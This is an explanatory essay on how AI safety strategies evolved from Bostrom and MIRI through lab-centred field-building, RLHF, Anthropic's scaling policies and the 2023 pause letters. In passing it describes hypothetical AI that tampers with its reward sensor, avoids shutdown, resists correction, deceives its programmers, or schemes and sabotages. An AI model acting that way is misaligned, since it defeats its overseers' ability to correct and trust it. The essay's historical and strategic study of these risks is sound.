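# How AI safety theories of victory shifted from 2014 to 2025

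## What was the plan in 2014?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters, including human extinction. People in the field worry most about superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. The main technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In 2014, the people most worried about superintelligence mainly hoped to find a technical solution in advance. By 2025, their main hope had shifted to funding a field and working inside AI companies, then to a public call for a pause, and then to strategies built around rivalry between states, though the older plans kept supporters throughout.

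Each of these plans is a *theory of victory*, meaning a desired end state in which the danger from AI is negligible and a plausible strategy for reaching it. The phrase comes from warfare. The end state has to last, because a non-negligible yearly risk of extinction would eventually lead to extinction if it persisted. It also has to leave people free to choose their future, which a perfectly secure dictatorship would not. The strategy has to be believable and give somebody something to do. Asking every AI company to stop voluntarily at once is not believable, and hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier gives nobody a task. This definition dates from 2024, and people writing in 2014 did not generally use the term.

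*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares nine such plans. They differ, among other things, on whether governments or private companies control the development of powerful AI, and whether that development happens in one project or many. They also differ on relations between states, which mattered much less in 2014. The plans of 2014 leaned heavily towards a single decisive project, with far less detail on whether a state, a company or a small non-profit should run it.

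### Bostrom's advice

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the subject to a wide public. Its strategy depends on the speed of the *takeoff*, Bostrom's term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. An AI able to rewrite its own software or design better hardware could accelerate its own improvement. If the takeoff lasted hours or days, the first project to begin one would probably finish before any rival started, and would then hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. A takeoff over months or years might or might not give one project such a lead. If a project did gain it, the goals of its system would determine what happened to everyone. Since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, a system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to resist correction.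 Bostrom concluded that somebody must solve the *control problem*, how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want, before anyone builds one.

Bostrom's practical advice fills the last two chapters and starts from *differential technological development*. He doubted that anyone could block a useful technology forever, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones. For AI, that meant finishing safety research before anyone built the machines that would need it.

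He also urged teams to collaborate. Teams in a close race have a motive to skimp on safety, and the loser may have a motive for violence. Working together reduces both motives and lets researchers share ideas about control. To make collaboration easier, he proposed the *common good principle*, that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. For example, a company could promise to share out profits above some extremely high threshold. The promise would cost almost nothing when made, because hardly any company expects to reach the threshold.

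The book's final chapter discusses what to do under uncertainty. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), the closing instalment of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom wanted people to prioritise problems where an early answer matters over problems that can wait, and to prefer projects that look good under many assumptions. Strategic analysis and capacity building met this standard. Strategic analysis is mainly a search for *crucial considerations*, ideas that could reverse one's view of whether an intervention helps or harms. Capacity building means gathering capable people and well-informed donors who can respond when such an idea turns up. Technical safety research appears only further down, among other things that might be cost-effective.

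Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought all of this was premature. He compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, and said he did not know how to do anything productive about a danger that was perhaps hundreds of years away. One participant in Grace's group granted that technical work might be intractable for the moment, but argued that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to see coming, while the moment when safety work becomes possible might pass unnoticed or arrive too late.

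### MIRI's version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 and the oldest organisation devoted to the risk from superintelligence, centred its plan on technical research. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the plan in October 2013 to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, who went on to lead the funder Open Philanthropy, and the machine learning researchers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published the following January, Yudkowsky says that civilisation is not handling the problem and probably won't start, so the mission is "just go do it". MIRI planned to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems to solve before building a safe superintelligence, raise the money to pay them, and run research workshops.

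He had little hope of handing results to a reckless AI project thirty years later and making its system safe. The builders would have to have worked from the start with far more caution than any project did at the time. A project that cautious did not "necessarily" have to be in MIRI's basement.

Steinhardt disagreed that safety had to be built in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical safety work researchers did, the later in a system's development they could add safety. Amodei asked why a vision module built from ordinary neural networks should be dangerous. Yudkowsky was mostly content with such modules, but he worried about the parts of a system that set policy and modify the system itself, where one error could permanently warp its purpose. He did not think testing could rule out such errors. A thousand successful trials support a forecast about the next trial only if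 it comes from the same distribution, and becoming superintelligent would change conditions that no earlier trial had varied.

Soares and Fallenstein published a public version of the plan fourteen months later, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. MIRI's accompanying *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, one for each major problem area.

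Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with mathematics by comparing general intelligence to chess. The full tree of possible chess games is far too large for any program to search, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that does search it. His description gave programmers something to approximate with their shortcuts and a way to judge whether a shortcut was sound. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similarly exact statement of the problem of general intelligence, so that engineers could later explain why a practical system solves it. They thought testing alone would not be enough, and cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillator, instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out those computers would not have revealed this.

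One of their open problems concerns decision theory. Suppose two copies of the same deterministic program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the other player's move as fixed, so defecting gains a point either way (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each. But two copies of one program must make the same move, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, and a program that took this into account would cooperate.

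It is hard to turn "took this into account" into a rule that also covers an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time. With a 98 per cent match, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. But this calculation assumes that the match would persist if the program chose differently than it does, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of when that is true. The program will make only one of the two moves, so supposing that it makes the other describes a logically impossible world. Soares and Fallenstein called this the problem of *logical counterfactuals*. They thought it would matter in practice because real agents deal with others who predict them fairly well. They worried that causal reasoning might be good enough to produce a superintelligence, and still lead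 it to act badly in such cases even if its goals were right.

They expected early smarter-than-human systems to take over much of the remaining research, but thought some of it was unsafe to hand over. In their view, nobody should ask a machine with a motive to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove that motive. They also admitted that their results could help people build intelligent systems, aligned or not, and that the work might turn out to be irrelevant. They answered the worry about irrelevance by saying that the alternative was to try to produce all the theory at the last minute. The first version had called it crucial that "the theory come first", but *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a revised version, made the slightly weaker claim that only "certain theoretical insights" had to come first.

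### Who was supposed to build it?

Neither version specified who would build the AI, and people who were close to MIRI still disagree about what it intended. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) describes the plan of about 2013 as building a "world-altering Friendly AI" ("Friendly" is the older word for aligned). Dai, who had argued against the idea since 2004, repeated the charge in 2026 in an exchange with Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher who now works on the theory of agents. Dai wrote that MIRI had meant to build a self-improving AI with a small team, possibly with only one philosopher on it. By 2016 MIRI was moving to a more limited AI that would carry out one *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. Ngo suspected that Dai overstated how much of the building MIRI meant to do itself, and asked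 for evidence that MIRI still held the plan in 2016.

For the years up to 2013, the evidence favours Dai. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* found a recording, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky explains that somebody has to build a friendly AI and adds, "'Someone' is us." In a 2013 post, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating it. The October 2013 transcript fits that wording, since Yudkowsky wanted a project with MIRI's standards but did not much mind which organisation ran it.

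There is less evidence after that. The 2014 agenda reads as advice to any designer. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that about half its time would go to a second agenda, on systems that learn from data, and framed alignment in terms of "the interests of the operators", whoever they might be. In a fundraising post of December 2017 MIRI reasoned backwards from a stable world to a minimal aligned AI that could bring it about, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private. Both posts are compatible with an intention to build such an AI, but MIRI stated no such intention in either. Dai relies on the absence of a clear retraction and on what Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, told him about recruitment for a serious push towards advanced AI. Another commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years,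 recalled that the plan was instead to make progress on alignment, build a public field around it, and improve the judgement of the people who would take the big decisions. After objections, Dai softened his post, which had first described an AI meant "to take over the world".

So Dai seems right about the ambition of 2013, and has only second-hand testimony for its survival as a building plan after 2016.

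Ngo had another answer, which doesn't depend on who would build the AI. A plan that starts with understanding agents *fails gracefully*. If the theory never comes, nobody has spent vast amounts of money and computing power on machines they don't understand, and if it does come, everyone can think more clearly about what to do next. This is persuasive as a defence of the research, since a paper on logical counterfactuals that leads nowhere endangers no one.

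It helps less with the last step. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai argued that a small team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to so many different philosophical problems. In a later post he argued that the plan was therefore either pointless or reckless, because the team could never be justifiably sure it had found every hidden flaw and would have to either never launch or launch anyway. He added that success would have given a few people power over the world without its consent, and that the team's example drew others into the race. Shane Legg encountered the idea of general AI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 and later co-founded DeepMind, whose founders Yudkowsky introduced to the investor Peter Thiel.

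Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the plan, partly as devil's advocate. He replied that the talks and introductions were publicity, and that MIRI could have tried to build an AI without them. On the risks, he said the plan's supporters had always known it was a very bad plan but thought every other plan was worse. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and invest in raising human intelligence first. Byrnes expected that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI as much as safe AI, so the two disagree mainly about whether anyone can delay AI for long enough.

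### How the plan lost its standing

Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky's group in 2013 that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which was close to what happened. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, improved year after year as companies added data and computing power, and engineers did not need a theory of logical counterfactuals to make it work. The 2014 agenda was based on the concern that capable systems would arrive before the understanding needed to align them, so progress without theory did not refute its argument. But that progress used up the time in which researchers were supposed to develop the theory.

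Researchers did not produce the theory either. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI's research would be relevant to real systems, and at the end of 2020 MIRI itself reported that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Dai, a critic of the plan, says MIRI dropped it mainly because of new evidence of how hard alignment is. MIRI's researchers had credited the work of one early contributor to the mathematics for a result on cooperation between programs. That contributor now calls the subject extremely enjoyable but sees little connection between it and the AIs that companies are building.

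On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Although the title was partly an April Fool's joke, the assessment was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises his view that humanity was very likely doomed, that nobody had a workable strategy or was on course to find one, and that people should therefore try to raise the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Going from a 0.1 to a 0.2 per cent chance of survival counts about as much as going from 33 to 50 per cent.

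Yudkowsky chose the scale for a psychological reason. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who believe nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some actions are clearly better than others. Yudkowsky offered them a goal they could still make progress on. The reply accepted that aim but called the framing depressing, and preferred the approach of a card player who plays for whatever draws could still win the game. Some theorists also rejected the forecast. Around the same time, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, put the chance of success at about 30 per cent.

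MIRI later turned to campaigning for a halt to AI development, and in 2024 it parted ways with its remaining agent foundations team. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found the decision hard to understand. The reader argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something, and that the team had been working on problems MIRI believed somebody had to solve.

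## Why did funders and researchers turn to the AI companies?

Open Philanthropy, the largest early funder of AI safety, had a different plan from MIRI's. The organisation, later renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to build a research field where hardly any existed, and it soon decided that the AI companies were a central part of that field. In 2015 it helped Elon Musk pay for a round of research grants at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In May 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why his senior staff would now spend more time on AI than on any other cause.

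Karnofsky's case began with the stakes of *transformative AI*, which his *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and few people were working on the dangers. His main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early, since the first dangerous systems might have nothing in common with the AI of 2016. He had less reason for that doubt if the systems were only 20 years away. Researchers had also given him examples of problems to start on. For instance, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might discover how to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then avoid being switched off. It could pass every test until it became clever enough to do this.

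Building a field meant paying for researchers, academic centres, fellowships, workshops and policy analysis. Karnofsky thought this worthwhile even if the early research produced nothing useful, because it would get more people with technical training thinking about the problem. The clearest example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, expecting an academic centre to help establish safety as a research subject and make it easier for newcomers to learn. By 2024 Open Philanthropy listed more than 240 grants in its AI programme.

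Karnofsky did not want the field to campaign. He thought government regulation in 2016 would probably do harm, by slowing useful systems or driving research abroad, and he worried that alarming press coverage would lead to it. He also saw a risk of hearing only from people who agreed with him. His staff requested conversations with 35 AI researchers, making a special effort to find sceptics, and held 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of being sceptics had declined to talk, which made the conversations weaker evidence that strong scepticism was rare.

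### A grant to MIRI and a seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grants show how its priorities differed from MIRI's. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about the research and organised reviews of five of MIRI's best recent papers and results. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), its technical advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that had persuaded Karnofsky to make AI a priority. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early.

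In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research as a whole, but now thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had made several others.

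OpenAI, then a non-profit, got eight times as much over the same number of years. In March, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, and much less on how OpenAI would spend the money. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading industry organisations trying to build transformative AI. It thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected a close relationship to make safety work more respectable and to leave it better placed to respond to unpredictable developments.

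The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leaders.

The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected within weeks. OpenAI's backers had pledged about a billion dollars, so $30 million was only 3 per cent of its eventual funds. Hoffman argued that the benefit to OpenAI must therefore be endorsement rather than money. He predicted that a year later, people deciding how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI among the safety grants and assume that the experts approved of it. One commenter replied that pledged money is not the same as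 money received, so the grant might matter a good deal. Hoffman thought that would be worse, because the grant would then be enlarging an organisation he believed increased the danger from AI.

Later defenders of the grant mostly dispute that the money was important. One, who had reread the 2016 messages and discussed them with Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and thought it would more likely have turned to investors sooner. Karnofsky told an interviewer that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, but that the grant was largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that OpenAI's overall effect on the world is highly debatable. Another defender conceded part of Hoffman's point, because the endorsement implied by the grant may have led many safety-minded people to work at OpenAI.

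There is little public evidence of what the board seat achieved. Its defenders say it increased attention to alignment at OpenAI, but they have not pointed to a specific decision it changed, and one of them said confidentiality agreements prevent this. The board's power was also limited. When OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, much of the staff took his side and he returned within days.

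### Why safety research needed current models

Researchers had their own reason to want to be inside the companies, and Christiano did the most to explain it. He wrote about *prosaic* AI, meaning general AI that engineers build from known methods without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If that was possible, safety researchers could study existing neural networks and expect some of the results to carry over to general AI, without waiting for the kind of theory MIRI wanted. Ngo (2026) recounts in *What just happened?* that Christiano was arguing both with people who thought nobody could do useful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like, and with people, especially at MIRI, who thought prosaic AI was probably impossible to align.

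The main practical result was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) says he always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people cannot judge every answer well and a model might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage. He wanted to build the simple version first, study how it failed, and then try something harder, such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

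Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, went further and argued for stronger language models, because people can only give useful feedback to a model that understands them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving, who led the early work on giving human feedback to language models, remembered struggling to make the models follow instructions until the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano apparently opposed this strategy inside the company. Each step of the reasoning is plausible, but it gave safety researchers a reason to build the most capable models they could.

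### Anthropic's argument

In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They extended the case for working on current models into a case for running a company. If powerful AI is coming anyway, they argued, it is better for careful developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. A leading company can study the newest models, and governments will listen to it. It can also adopt safety practices that its rivals feel pressure to match, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". The company loses these advantages if it falls behind, so it has to keep making its models more capable.

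Anthropic's first paper shows how closely the two aims were connected. It described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was inventing the thing it proposed to align. But he praises the company for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Claude back for fear of speeding up the race. Waiting did not prevent the race, and one of Ngo's readers thought Anthropic had probably lost a great deal of public influence as a result, which would also be a loss for safety according to the founding argument.

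### The plan in mid-2024

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who helped to set out the idea of conditional commitments, looked back in April 2026 on what he called "the plan" of two years earlier. As he describes it in the series *Have we already lost?* (2026), it had three steps:

1. Buy time. Companies would make *conditional commitments*, promises to hold back training or release if tests showed a stated danger and safeguards were not ready. A less popular alternative was for one company to get many months ahead and then spend its lead on safety.
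2. Get research labour from AI that is powerful, but not too powerful. The methods for keeping it under control could be makeshift, as long as they worked on models that made researchers two or three times as productive.
3. Turn that labour into technical and policy solutions. Chan thinks this step got the least effort, and many people hoped to improvise.

The plan assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment on their own. MIRI's researchers had warned in 2014 that some of this work was unsafe to hand over to AI, but in 2024 the plan's supporters hoped that moderately capable models would be useful before they were dangerous. Not everyone shared this hope. A reader called this the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where many safety groups work, and said that Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had put much of its effort into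 keeping other plans going.

Chan now thinks voluntary commitments are unlikely to hold, and the history of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy supports his view. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind their abilities. Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version, from February 2026, because it was unilateral. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

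OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies after Anthropic's, as the founding argument predicted. But Chan considers them much less strict about when a company may continue, and many other companies' policies don't mention withdrawing a model. He thinks Musk's xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026.

Other parts of the plan also suffered. AI progress was so fast that Chan could no longer rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028, and the more ambitious technical research, such as attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, had not produced major results. He also estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and regretted that the field had lost its independence. One reader called that an exaggeration, because many safety organisations are not part of Anthropic. Another pointed out that the most worrying behaviour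 does not appear in small models, which makes technical work much harder for anyone without access to a large one. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes a similar complaint about effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied much of the field's money and staff.

The second step went better than Chan expected. In 2024 Anthropic's best model was only slightly better than one OpenAI had released a year earlier, and many people doubted the company could keep up. By 2026 its models were as good as OpenAI's, although it had less computing power. Makeshift alignment methods also kept working on more capable models than some people had thought possible. As of April 2026 Chan had seen no model coherently pursue its own goals or deliberately try to sabotage a company's work. A reader replied that this was at best consistent with a well-known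 pessimistic forecast, in which systematic scheming begins only with more advanced systems.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes a more serious criticism of the plan, arguing that safety researchers did much to start the race they feared. Much of his evidence is about who did what, and that part is strong. Amodei led the training of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's safety researchers developed methods for training language models with human feedback, and a team that grew out of theirs produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In 2021 several others joined the OpenAI researcher John Schulman to work on WebGPT, which could search the web, because they thought a model would be more honest if it could look things up. ChatGPT drew on both projects, and a member of the team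 described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he helped to start its first large language model and led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback.

It is much harder to say how much later all this would have happened without them. Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that Schulman's team would have built something equally good anyway.

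Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, disagreed. He compared the effect of ChatGPT to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI research and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that people had underestimated language models and would have discovered this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought that if one applied Habryka's way of counting to every important event in the field, such as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI or the original release of GPT-3, the effects would add up to far more than the total they were supposed to explain.

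Ngo doubts that imitation would have been enough. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He treats the larger model as one that OpenAI had already trained to imitate good examples. In the InstructGPT paper's abstract, however, the larger model is plain GPT-3. If that was the comparison, the result shows that training on human feedback works better than no further training, but it is little evidence on whether it works better than imitation.

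He has a better answer to the claim that someone else would have done the same. By 2022 that someone else was most likely another safety researcher, at DeepMind or Anthropic, who was making the same excuse. Each of them may have been right that refusing alone would change little, but they could have refused together. Even if they had, Google, Facebook and the universities would have continued. One critic of Ngo's post accepts that safety researchers sped things up, but by two to four years at most.

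Some researchers argued that speeding up AI development was good for safety. If they held back while computers kept improving, the eventual builders of powerful AI would have a large stock of unused computing power, known as an *overhang*, and progress would be dangerously sudden. Ngo replied that people used this argument to justify speeding up one part of AI development after another, until there was almost nothing left that could slow it down later. A commenter defended the argument, saying that what matters is how fast AI improves once it is close to dangerous. If it reaches that stage earlier, less hardware is available and people have longer to respond. The commenter conceded that early successes might attract more investment in hardware, which would weaken the benefit.

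Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI that is hard for people to check, accepted that alignment research had often made AI more valuable and so attracted more investment. But he wanted Ngo to count the benefits too. Current models mostly refrain from harm they could do, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that he is not confident the acceleration was bad for the world. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size, after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. He stands by the narrower accusation that researchers who said they were advancing safety ahead of capabilities did central work on capabilities, and that their colleagues were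 too reluctant to say so.

Jan Kulveit, who works with a small alignment group in Prague, thinks the incentives made this hard to avoid. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their thoughts, and decided not to publish them. The group got no credit for this restraint, and for the next few years it struggled to raise money and keep its staff.

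## What did the 2023 call for a pause change?

Kulveit's group held back on its own, but until the end of 2022 hardly anyone in AI safety argued that the whole industry should do the same. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and had then given up, but still dismissed stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating too many people. She thought they were holding the two goals to different standards of ambition.

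Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had collected the usual reasons not to campaign for slowing AI down. A campaign in America would mostly slow American companies, particularly the careful ones, and global coordination looked hopeless. It would also turn AI companies against the safety researchers who had spent years befriending them, a serious setback for anyone who planned to work inside those companies. Grace replied that AI researchers had no right to endanger the world, and that many of them were worried too. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. She also thought people exaggerated how unusual restraint would be. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year, and hardly any country pursues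 human cloning.

Her essay came out three weeks after ChatGPT, which showed the public how capable AI had become and set off open competition between large companies. In February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of the company's new search engine that he wanted people to know "we made [Google] dance". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

### Three different requests

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs could keep selling existing products and doing other research. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system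 following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Lawmakers would work on new regulators, the tracking of large computing facilities, audits and liability for harm.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly answered this by suggesting a limit on the total computation used in a training run, a rough measure of the resulting model's power. Inspectors would then have something to measure, but the institute did not say who the inspectors would be.

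The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers who had advised on the text. The list eventually reached 31,810 names. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter's request was too modest, because he expected a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every specialised chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing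 cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. After many readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, he clarified that he meant conventional strikes on a country that might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He did not expect any government to adopt the policy.

The third text was a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The three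 heads could all sign because signing did not require them to stop anything.

### Six months later

No company paused. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declined to commit to a pause within days of the letter. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) likened the letter to a starting gun and listed, among other items, Amazon's September announcement that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute itself concluded that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

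The letter had more effect on what people were willing to say. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. It reported that voters had since become worried, companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and regulators from Europe to China had rushed to finish their rules. Some of this would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were frightening people at the same time. One signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) of too many photo opportunities and no new laws. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the company Inflection AI, thought the letter had damaged its organisers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

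### The objections

Many critics feared that careful developers would stop while reckless ones carried on. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may be right, but the argument supports only a short pause, which leaves less time to accomplish anything.

Grace had a more general reply, which starts from a simple arms race. Building a weapon uses one unit of a player's resources, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Now suppose the weapon is an AI, and that if anyone builds it there is a 50 per cent chance that each player loses everything, which is ten units. A player who builds alone uses one unit and has an even chance of gaining or losing ten, so the expected result is −1. If both build, each uses one unit and has an even chance of losing ten,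 so the expected result for each is −6.

| Your expected result | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best move is now to do whatever the other player does, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90 per cent. Grace made the numbers up, so the thresholds mean little in themselves. But the example shows that whether it makes sense to race depends on how dangerous the AI is, and people who say "we must race" have often not assessed that danger first.

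She also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one case, the chance of doom from unaligned AI was only 7 per cent and the rival did no safety work. The other side still did best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of finishing first, because it could bring the rival halfway to full safety. This result depends on the rival using the research.

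A mutual pause would avoid the problem if both sides kept to it. In Alexander's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that America and China stop together, but the opponent keeps answering as if America would stop alone. The supporter would rather discuss whether China would agree and whether it would cheat.

Another objection was that a pause covering only large training runs would build up an overhang of unused computing power. A commenter on Nora Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* thought powerful AI would then probably arrive later but with a shorter final stretch, which is when people would most need time. Supporters can respond by proposing limits on hardware and algorithms too, as Yudkowsky did with his falling cap, but this makes the pause much more expensive. A reader of a similar proposal by Karnofsky estimated that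 a hardware pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle chipmakers like Nvidia, and doubted that the public would accept it.

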